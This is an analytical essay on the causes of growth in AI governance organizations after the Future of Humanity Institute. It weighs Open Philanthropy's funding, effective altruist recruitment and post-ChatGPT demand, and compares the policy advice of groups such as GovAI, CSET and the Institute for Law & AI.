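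### The group that began at Yale

Allan Dafoe set up his first research group on the politics of AI at Yale in 2016, with money from Open Philanthropy. A political scientist with a good idea and an outside donor could evidently start such a group without a job at FHI. If Oxford had not hired him, he could probably have carried on at Yale, where he already had a post and funding for two assistants.

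The group was less independent of FHI than its location suggests. Carrick Flynn of FHI helped set it up, and Dafoe planned from the start to do part of the work in Oxford. Dafoe turned from studying war to studying AI partly out of concern for the people who would never be born if humanity died out, and Bostrom had already argued from the same concern. FHI is the most likely source, since Dafoe was already writing a paper with Bostrom, but he could have found the argument elsewhere. Ough traces this concern for the far future to the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome as well as to Bostrom.

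The Yale case is therefore evidence that both FHI and its funder, Open Philanthropy, contributed. Dafoe might still have led a research group without FHI, though perhaps on another subject. If Open Philanthropy had not provided funding, he might have worked on AI governance without a group of his own. It is harder to say whether a group at Yale would have grown as large as the one in Oxford, which became FHI's biggest team and then the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

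### What Open Philanthropy was trying to build

The case for Open Philanthropy as the main cause of the growth starts with its stated plan. Berger and Oehlsen write that in the early years it supported academic research, set up institutions to investigate policy, and built "talent pipelines". In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, based partly on how fast AI was improving, so its reason to act did not come only from philosophers.

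Muehlhauser says the money went to research and training instead of campaigns for particular laws because Open Philanthropy often didn't know whether a policy would do good or harm, which he calls sign uncertainty. For example, stricter rules in America and Europe might make AI safer, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower standards.

His arithmetic shows why this matters to a donor. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. But suppose, as an illustration, that the 40% consists of a 25% chance of that benefit and a 15% chance of an equally large harm. The expected benefit falls to 25 − 15 = 10 units, and each one costs $100,000. A donor in this position will often do better to pay people to find out which policies are good. In practice, this meant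 funding think tanks, fellowships and scholarships.

If the funder was the main cause, organizations should have appeared where it spent money, whether or not they had people from FHI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington is strong evidence for this. Open Philanthropy has given it about $102 million, nearly three times what it gave FHI and GovAI together, although CSET's founding director had been affiliated with FHI only briefly, long before CSET opened. The Oxford researchers had also begun work on AI before the large grants came, whereas CSET had two employees a month before it opened with $55 million.

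Later grants also went well beyond FHI's alumni. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who put it into RAND's centre for technology and security policy. Matheny had been at both FHI and CSET, but RAND would exist without FHI. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy and education. It gave £686,000 to Pivotal Research for fellowships and $1.2 million to the Safe AI Forum for AI policy work (*Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*). Its short entries for these last three grants do not mention FHI as a reason for them.

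The funder did not insist on one set of conclusions either. Berger and Oehlsen mention that two groups it had funded published contrasting results in the same debate. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other, at RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. A donor that supports both sides of a disagreement would probably have found other researchers to fund if FHI had never opened.

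The growth in organizations is hard to match to total spending because Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to publish a yearly total for AI governance alone. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* covers all the funder's AI grants, including those for technical research, and finds that the annual amount rose by about $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021. But this trend explains only 42% of the variation between years, and with seven data points it could be due to chance (p = 0.11). CSET's first grant was almost six times the average yearly increase.

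The funder's dominance is better documented than its growth. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls it the biggest in the field "by far". In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of the money and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also said that many of its best grantees wanted most of their money to come from other sources. A grantee that enforces such a limit can accept another dollar from Good Ventures only when someone else gives one, so a shortage of other donors limits its budget even when Good Ventures is willing to give more.

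### Money that FHI could not spend

A willing donor was not enough to make FHI grow in its last years. Much of its 2018 award went unspent because the faculty was slow to hire and later froze hiring, and by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's money had very different results outside FHI. CSET grew from two employees to 63 in about five years, and GovAI doubled its staff between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. GovAI worked on the same subject as FHI, its former parent, with some of the same people, and the most obvious difference between them was that GovAI could hire.

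This is only weak evidence against Open Philanthropy as the main cause of the wider growth. FHI expanded after the grants of 2017 and 2018 until the faculty stopped its growth, and Open Philanthropy went on funding similar work in places that could use the money. For funding to produce growth, it had to go to a host that could hire, but that host did not have to be FHI.

### Where the recruits came from

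Effective altruism could explain the growth if it produced people who wanted to reduce risks from AI and would have looked for a way to do so even if FHI had not been hiring. Flynn, for example, was committed enough to start at FHI as a volunteer. Dafoe wrote his research agenda partly for effective altruists. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before she became an FHI affiliate.

The movement and its funders also created ways into the field that did not go through Oxford. Muehlhauser praises the career guides, podcasts and job listings of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. BlueDot Impact, which Open Philanthropy has funded, has taught more than 4,500 people in its online courses on AI safety. Open Philanthropy has also funded MATS, a research programme that reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These figures include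 many technical researchers, and not everyone who takes a course goes on to work in the field, but the numbers are far larger than anything FHI attempted. Open Philanthropy also ran its own fellowship in Washington, and expected most of its fellows to have no policy experience.

FHI itself helped shape the movement, which weakens this explanation. Ough writes that effective altruism was concerned with poverty in developing countries when Toby Ord helped found it, and turned to the long-run future as AI advanced. Ord worked at FHI, and Sandberg lists existential risk among the ideas that the movement took from the institute. Without FHI, the movement might have had just as many members, but most of them might have worked on problems of poverty such as malaria.

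The effective altruism movement also can't explain organizations that recruit from outside it. The Ada Lovelace Institute came from a British charity that didn't need effective altruists, and large technology companies started the Partnership on AI.

### Before and after ChatGPT

If demand after ChatGPT created these organizations, most of them should date from 2023 or later. The table lists when some well-known ones started. It leaves out many small organizations, so it can show which explanations fail in particular cases but not how fast the field grew.

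| Period | Connected with FHI through a founder, first director, origin, research or partnership | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012), Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2016) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2000), Data & Society (2014), Future of Life Institute (by 2015), Partnership on AI (2016) |
| 2017 to November 2022 | FHI's governance program (2017; independent as GovAI in 2021), CSET (2019), AI Objectives Institute (by 2021), Cooperative AI Foundation (by 2021) | AI Now Institute (2017), Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) |
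| After November 2022 | AVERI (announced 2026) | UK AI Safety Institute (2023), European AI Office (2024) |

ChatGPT can't have caused the founding of the organizations in the first two rows, which include nearly all of those connected to FHI and most of the best-known ones that aren't. The government bodies are different, because they began after ministers had become worried about the most advanced systems. Berger and Oehlsen write that since ChatGPT's release, governments, especially those of the United States and China, have prioritized competing in AI and getting access to computer chips.

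Staff numbers suggest that demand had a large effect on growth, though not necessarily on the earlier foundings. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 500 people worked on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy and advocacy, in 2025. The same author's 2022 estimate was about 100. That would be growth of about 71% a year, more than twice the long-run rate of 30%.

The comparison is not entirely reliable. If the field grew 30% a year to reach 500 people in 2025, it would have had about 230 in 2022, so the earlier estimate may have been too low. The same analysis finds that steady growth fits the years from 2010 to 2025 well, even though the graphs rise faster from around 2023. A reader also pointed out that dozens of organizations seemed to be missing. If many of them are new, the recent acceleration was sharper than it looks.

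Applications to GovAI rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, an increase too sudden for any research agenda from 2018 to explain. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that progress in AI had brought in more qualified researchers and increased the political appetite for advocacy, leading to many new initiatives. It said this even though it could easily have claimed more of the credit for its own grants. Berger and Oehlsen add that AI's growing economic importance has produced well-financed opposition to many safety efforts. FHI and its donors didn't intend this opposition, so some political organizing would have happened without them.

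### What founders gave as their reasons

The founders' accounts mostly describe immediate circumstances. GovAI left Oxford because Dafoe could not combine his university post with a job at DeepMind, according to its announcement at the time. Sandberg jokes that he and Peter Eckersley started the AI Objectives Institute while putting off a paper. Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI to have more independence, and later announced AVERI. For CSET, the fullest explanation comes from its funder, which wanted governments to have good advice before they made important decisions about AI.

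None of these people gave FHI's influence, Open Philanthropy's money or effective altruism as a sufficient reason. People tend to explain a decision by what changed just before it, and they can easily take for granted years of exposure to an idea or a donor known to be interested in it. The accounts are therefore most useful for explaining the timing of each founding and are poor evidence about its deeper causes.

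### Did the hiring freeze create more organizations?

Sandberg writes that the departures after 2020 severely reduced FHI while building up its alumni network and an "ecosystem of new nonprofits". This is plausible, because if an institute can't hire or renew contracts, its people have to continue their work elsewhere, and some may start their own organizations. If so, Oxford's faculty would have increased the number of organizations descended from FHI by making it a difficult place to work.

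GovAI is the best example, because it left in the year after the freeze began and Sandberg says it wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. If Oxford had been more accommodating, the same researchers might have formed one large institute instead of two organizations. They would have done much the same work, but FHI would have had one fewer successor. This is a good reason not to measure FHI's influence by its number of successors.

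The other cases are weaker. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and CSET both began before the freeze. Sandberg remained at FHI after helping to start the AI Objectives Institute. Ough reports that Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. It isn't a governance organization, and Ough doesn't say the freeze made him leave. Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter criticized Bostrom's management. Jade Leung and Dafoe, two of the governance group's leaders, joined OpenAI and DeepMind respectively instead of founding anything.

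Most people on FHI's short contracts would have left within a few years anyway, so the freeze mainly stopped others from replacing them. According to Ough, it applied to new research scholars as well as staff. The scholars' programme lasted two years, so if no exceptions were made, everyone who had joined by late 2020 would have finished by the end of 2022. The freeze may therefore have led to one more organization in 2021 and far fewer trained researchers afterwards.

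GovAI's fellowship has since taken enough people to replace the lost places, but it offers three months in AI governance rather than two years among philosophers, biologists and computer scientists. People who wanted the broader training lost one of the few places that offered it.

### Counterfactuals the evidence can't settle

At the gathering after FHI closed, Ord said the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The growth of AI governance after 2022 may have been overdetermined too. By then there was a rich donor, a large supply of recruits and a technology that worried governments, and any two of these would probably have produced new organizations. It is much less clear what would have happened if FHI had not existed in 2005.

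Open Philanthropy might have taken up AI governance without FHI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already warning about AI, and Open Philanthropy was following AI's progress itself. But it began this work the year after *Superintelligence* came out, and one of its grant investigators had written a report with Bostrom. Records of its discussions before 2015 might show whether it would have made the same choice without FHI, or made it several years later. Even a delay of three or four years could have mattered, because CSET and GovAI were founded only about that long before ChatGPT.

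FHI's effect on individual careers is also unknown. As with GovAI's fellowship, the best test would compare FHI's research scholars with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and FHI, whose staff could have collected the data, has closed.

It is unclear what governments would have built without this earlier work. Britain would probably have set up some kind of AI institute after ChatGPT, but it might have chosen different risks to study and had fewer experienced people to hire. Leung had worked on AI governance for about six years, at GovAI and then OpenAI, before she joined the British government in 2023. Without FHI, she might have spent those years on something else, or gone straight to an AI company and arrived in government with much the same expertise.

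## Do organizations with this origin give similar policy advice?

Organizations that came out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) share subjects, research methods and the assumption that AI could transform the world within decades. Their advice to governments is less similar, though it is hard to compare because they have mostly worked on different questions.

People and ideas from FHI didn't always end up in the same organizations. The first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington had been an FHI research associate, but CSET became known for its studies of computer chips. Some groups with no known founder from FHI hold views that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to spread. Matsakis (2023) described several of them in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Most critics object to the field's ideas and funding, so their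 criticism applies well beyond the organizations that FHI alumni started.

### A shared reading list

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, now form a single "epistemic community" with clearly defined values and its own methods of producing knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the movement.

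Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In the *Overthink* podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she explains that their research started from Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making fund. She says that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and that they read much the same books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the works of William MacAskill. Bostrom and Ord both worked at FHI, so this is good evidence that the institute influenced people who had never been there.

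In the typical career Ahmed and colleagues describe, a student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Members work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so a government that consults all three may hear the same view several times and mistake it for independent agreement.

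The study can't show how often this happens, or whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who often oppose the people in the study. Ahmed also met people who liked the community but rejected some of its ideas. Someone's funding is also an unreliable guide to their opinions. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to reduce their teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

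Ahmed objects that people in the community build on forum posts that no independent expert has reviewed. Her own paper appeared in a special issue whose authors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix that they wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had discouraged papers about power in computing. That may have been a good reason, but the process also meant less criticism from outsiders.

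*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn about monoculture, in which people who use the same methods make the same mistakes. It proposes that researchers document their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. Campos and Schiff point out that donors get little useful feedback on whether their strategies work, because the disasters they want to prevent may lie far in the future.

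Universities provide some outside criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took a similar risk when it left Oxford in 2021, though its researchers still published in academic journals that year, including *Security Studies*.

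The Princeton group began a second project, on the everyday work of people trying to align AI with human values, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Ahmed was due to present preliminary findings from the interviews in May 2025 (Science & Justice Research Center, 2025). Interviews could reveal disagreements that people don't air on public forums.

### The "TESCREAL" argument

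The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader accusation. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their 2024 paper, for which they used the writings of leading figures, investigative reports about projects and money, and histories of eugenics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

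1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements are closely connected to it.
2. The movements share members, a preoccupation with intelligence, and a belief that advanced technology will bring either utopia or catastrophe.
3. Rich supporters of these ideas have paid for much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).
4. Companies can use talk of future catastrophe to avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do.

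The transhumanist history fits FHI better than it fits most of the organizations that followed. FHI's first major project was about enhancing human abilities, and Bostrom had belonged to a transhumanist mailing list. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and a GovAI researcher who studies data centre costs need not have any opinion about transhumanism.

Torres also told Hendrix that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today without these ideologies. Torres thinks the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. These claims are hard to test. Belief in AGI may well have inspired the founders of some leading companies, but large technology companies would have had commercial reasons to improve language models anyway.

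Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a system for diagnosing one disease because they know what it is supposed to do, but they can't design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and his co-authors also worried about unpredictable systems in 2023, but they wanted governments to set safety standards for such systems. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined tools for particular purposes instead.

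The label "TESCREAL" does little to predict policy advice. Brennan asks whether it is informative at all in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay published by *Asterisk*, which Open Philanthropy also funds. The wealthy supporters whom Gebru and Torres name include Jaan Tallinn, who has funded GovAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants companies to develop AI faster. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, links to an essay in which Torres compares effective altruism with effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid AI development. Torres finds the two movements' visions of the future nearly identical, but even if they are, the movements give governments conflicting advice.

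### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) retold the story, describing the influence as covert and noting the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would make Congress focus on AI's long-term risks.

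Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He gave no source for the figure. He wondered how many other views lawmakers might hear if donors supported a wider range of people.

The number of fellows measures access to lawmakers. Measuring influence would require comparing what offices with and without these fellows did about AI. Open Philanthropy also ran a Washington fellowship under its own name and publicly explained how it worked, so it did not hide its wish to place people there. A lawmaker might still not have known who paid a particular fellow. In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Open Philanthropy conceded part of the criticism, though not the part about secrecy.

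Money from one donor can't fully explain why new groups had similar concerns. Matsakis describes three that had different sources of money in 2023:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance.
- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance.
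- Americans for Responsible Innovation had only the money of its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend.

The effective altruism movement is a better explanation. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. Daniel Colson, who leads the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, once co-directed a project to start such groups at every college, though he has tried to distance himself from the movement. Matsakis thinks policy organizations like these may disagree about details but belong to one tradition, and that lawmakers also need to hear from people outside it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did not answer her request for comment.

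### Comparing the advice

This section compares organizations' advice on what rules governments should set for the companies that build the most advanced AI, and on how governments should treat the chips and computing power those companies need. GovAI, CSET and AVERI, the auditing non-profit that Miles Brundage announced in 2026, all have some connection with FHI. The Institute for Law & AI's connection is unconfirmed, because its annual report names Christoph Winter as its founder and leaves open whether FHI's Cullen O'Keefe helped start it. DAIR, which has no documented link to FHI, serves as the comparison.

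| Organization | Rules for companies | Chips and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Supervision by a regulator; for Britain, a flexible one guided by principles (2025) | Research on export promotion and data centre costs (2025) |
| CSET | Not traced | Export controls together with allies (2019–2022) |
| AVERI | Outside audits (2026) | Not traced |
| Institute for Law & AI | Substantive federal policy, in exchange for overriding a few kinds of state law (2025) | Computing power as a promising target for regulation (2025) |
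| DAIR | Well-defined systems for particular uses instead of AGI (2024) | Not traced |

The entries for GovAI come from individual researchers, who may not speak for all their colleagues. The gaps also make it impossible to tell whether GovAI and CSET agree about chip exports. Research on promoting exports does not in itself imply that the United States should relax its controls.

GovAI, AVERI and the Institute for Law & AI take compatible positions on rules for companies. AVERI's outside audits would fit with GovAI's work on how independent reviewers could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. GovAI's researchers have criticized companies for reserving the right to weaken their precautions when a competitor releases a riskier model. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled much the same danger, that competition would weaken precautions, at FHI in 2013.

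The Institute for Law & AI gave more specific legal advice. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the institute concluded that the proposal raised serious problems under a Senate rule that limits what a budget bill may contain. Its researcher Charlie Bullock argued that federal law should override state laws gradually and only in narrow areas, and that the states should get substantive federal rules in return.

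GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI both favour flexible government. The institute describes a dilemma: regulating early may stifle innovation, but regulating late may mean losing control. It proposes "radical optionality", which means giving officials the information, skills and legal powers to change course as they learn more. Open Philanthropy had a similar reason for funding research before campaigns. The resemblance might come from a shared intellectual background, but anyone unsure how fast AI will develop could reach the same conclusion.

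Critics of this network also support regulation. Jenna Burrell, an affiliate of Data & Society, pointed out to Hendrix that governments license cars and set safety rules for them, and she wanted the same discussion about AI. The network and its critics differ more over what to regulate.

GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI have both studied compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. GovAI's researchers have forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by 2028. Lennart Heim, a former GovAI researcher, co-wrote a paper on thresholds that the institute published. The institute favours computing power as a target for regulation because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it.

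Such a rule makes sense if the main danger comes from the largest and most capable systems. It does little about the harms Ahmed describes in Overthink's interview, where hiring software learns from the CVs of white men from elite universities and face recognition leads the police to arrest the wrong person, because a small model can cause either one. Researchers who share an assumption about where the main danger comes from can therefore disagree about the details of a rule and still all overlook the same problem.

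These organizations also share methods. FHI was asking experts for probabilities in 2011, and GovAI still does. In 2025 its researchers asked biologists and forecasters how better language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. The researchers found that AI systems had already crossed thresholds that the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030, which is a reason for caution about relying on expert forecasts.

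GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI both think public bodies have too few experts, and both run fellowships to train more. Applications to the Institute for Law & AI's seasonal research fellowship rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. The shortage seems real, although organizations that train experts have an interest in finding one. The institute puts the annual budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at about $10 million, roughly a twentieth of the pay that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher.

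The two organizations have also advised the same officials. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Winter was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on the code's safety and security chapter. They contributed different expertise, but Ahmed worries about this kind of overlap.

The best way to compare these organizations' advice would be to read their submissions to the same government consultation, alongside those from outside groups. In April 2025, for example, the Institute for Law & AI commented on a draft report about advanced AI in California. Comparing its comments with any responses from CSET, GovAI and DAIR to the same draft would show where they disagreed.

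### From extinction to office work

GovAI's recent work covers much more than catastrophe. In one project, its researchers estimated how much of the work at American companies could be affected by language models. They combined existing estimates for each occupation with data on how many people each company employs in that occupation. For example, if half of a company's staff do jobs in which 30% of the tasks are exposed to AI, and the other half do jobs in which 10% are, the company's exposure is 20%, provided every job counts equally.

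One team found that AI could affect an average of 17% of work if people use language models directly, and 47% if companies also build them into some of their software. This doesn't mean that 17% or 47% of workers will lose their jobs. Another team ran a randomized trial of AI tools for legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks.

GovAI also studied why American companies want to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Its researchers estimated that a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre would have a similar total cost there and in the United States, so lower costs seem a poor explanation for the companies' interest. The researchers call the estimate provisional because nobody had yet built a centre that large in the Emirates and their model leaves out the time it takes to connect to the electricity grid.

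GovAI already studied this range of topics before the current demand for economic research. Garfinkel's report for 2021 lists work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI might affect developing countries and inequality. GovAI researchers also studied the ethics statements that a leading AI conference had required authors to write, a subject closer to AI ethics than to human extinction. Even so, GovAI expected AI to transform the world, and its researchers could hold similar opinions while studying many different topics.

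### Disagreements among the alumni

FHI's own researchers disagreed about what advanced AI would look like. Bostrom focused on a single superintelligent system, while Eric Drexler focused on many specialized services. If Drexler is right, governments have less reason to plan for one system with its own goals and more reason to watch how people combine the services. Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's director, has also reportedly published doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk, but this is unconfirmed.

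Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, found reason to be cautious about international agreements when they studied attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control between 1944 and 1951. According to Garfinkel's summary of their 2021 report, even radical proposals can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but the support may be weak or cynical. Both findings matter for anyone who hopes for a treaty on AI.

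Jeffrey Ding argues that countries can overtake an industrial leader by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their economies. He disagrees with the common view that the country that first masters an important technology benefits most from it. If he is right, governments should consider not only which country has the best AI model, but also whether ordinary firms can use AI and whether enough engineers know how to adapt it.

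His argument weakens the case for racing, since a lead of a few months matters less if the benefits take decades to spread. It also complicates the case for chip export controls, because delaying a rival's best model might make little difference in the long run unless the controls also stop the rival's businesses from using AI widely.

Ding has nevertheless worked closely with Dafoe, whose 2018 research agenda took sudden breakthroughs seriously. In 2021 they wrote that technologies like electricity affect military power broadly, but with a delay. Ding later joined GovAI's board, so his views did not exclude him from the network. Whether his argument applies to AI depends largely on how similar AI is to electricity. Factories needed years to install new machines and reorganize their work, and businesses may need to make similar changes to use AI. But if AI systems could largely adapt themselves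 to each business, they might spread far faster than electricity did, and an early lead could matter more than Ding's examples suggest.
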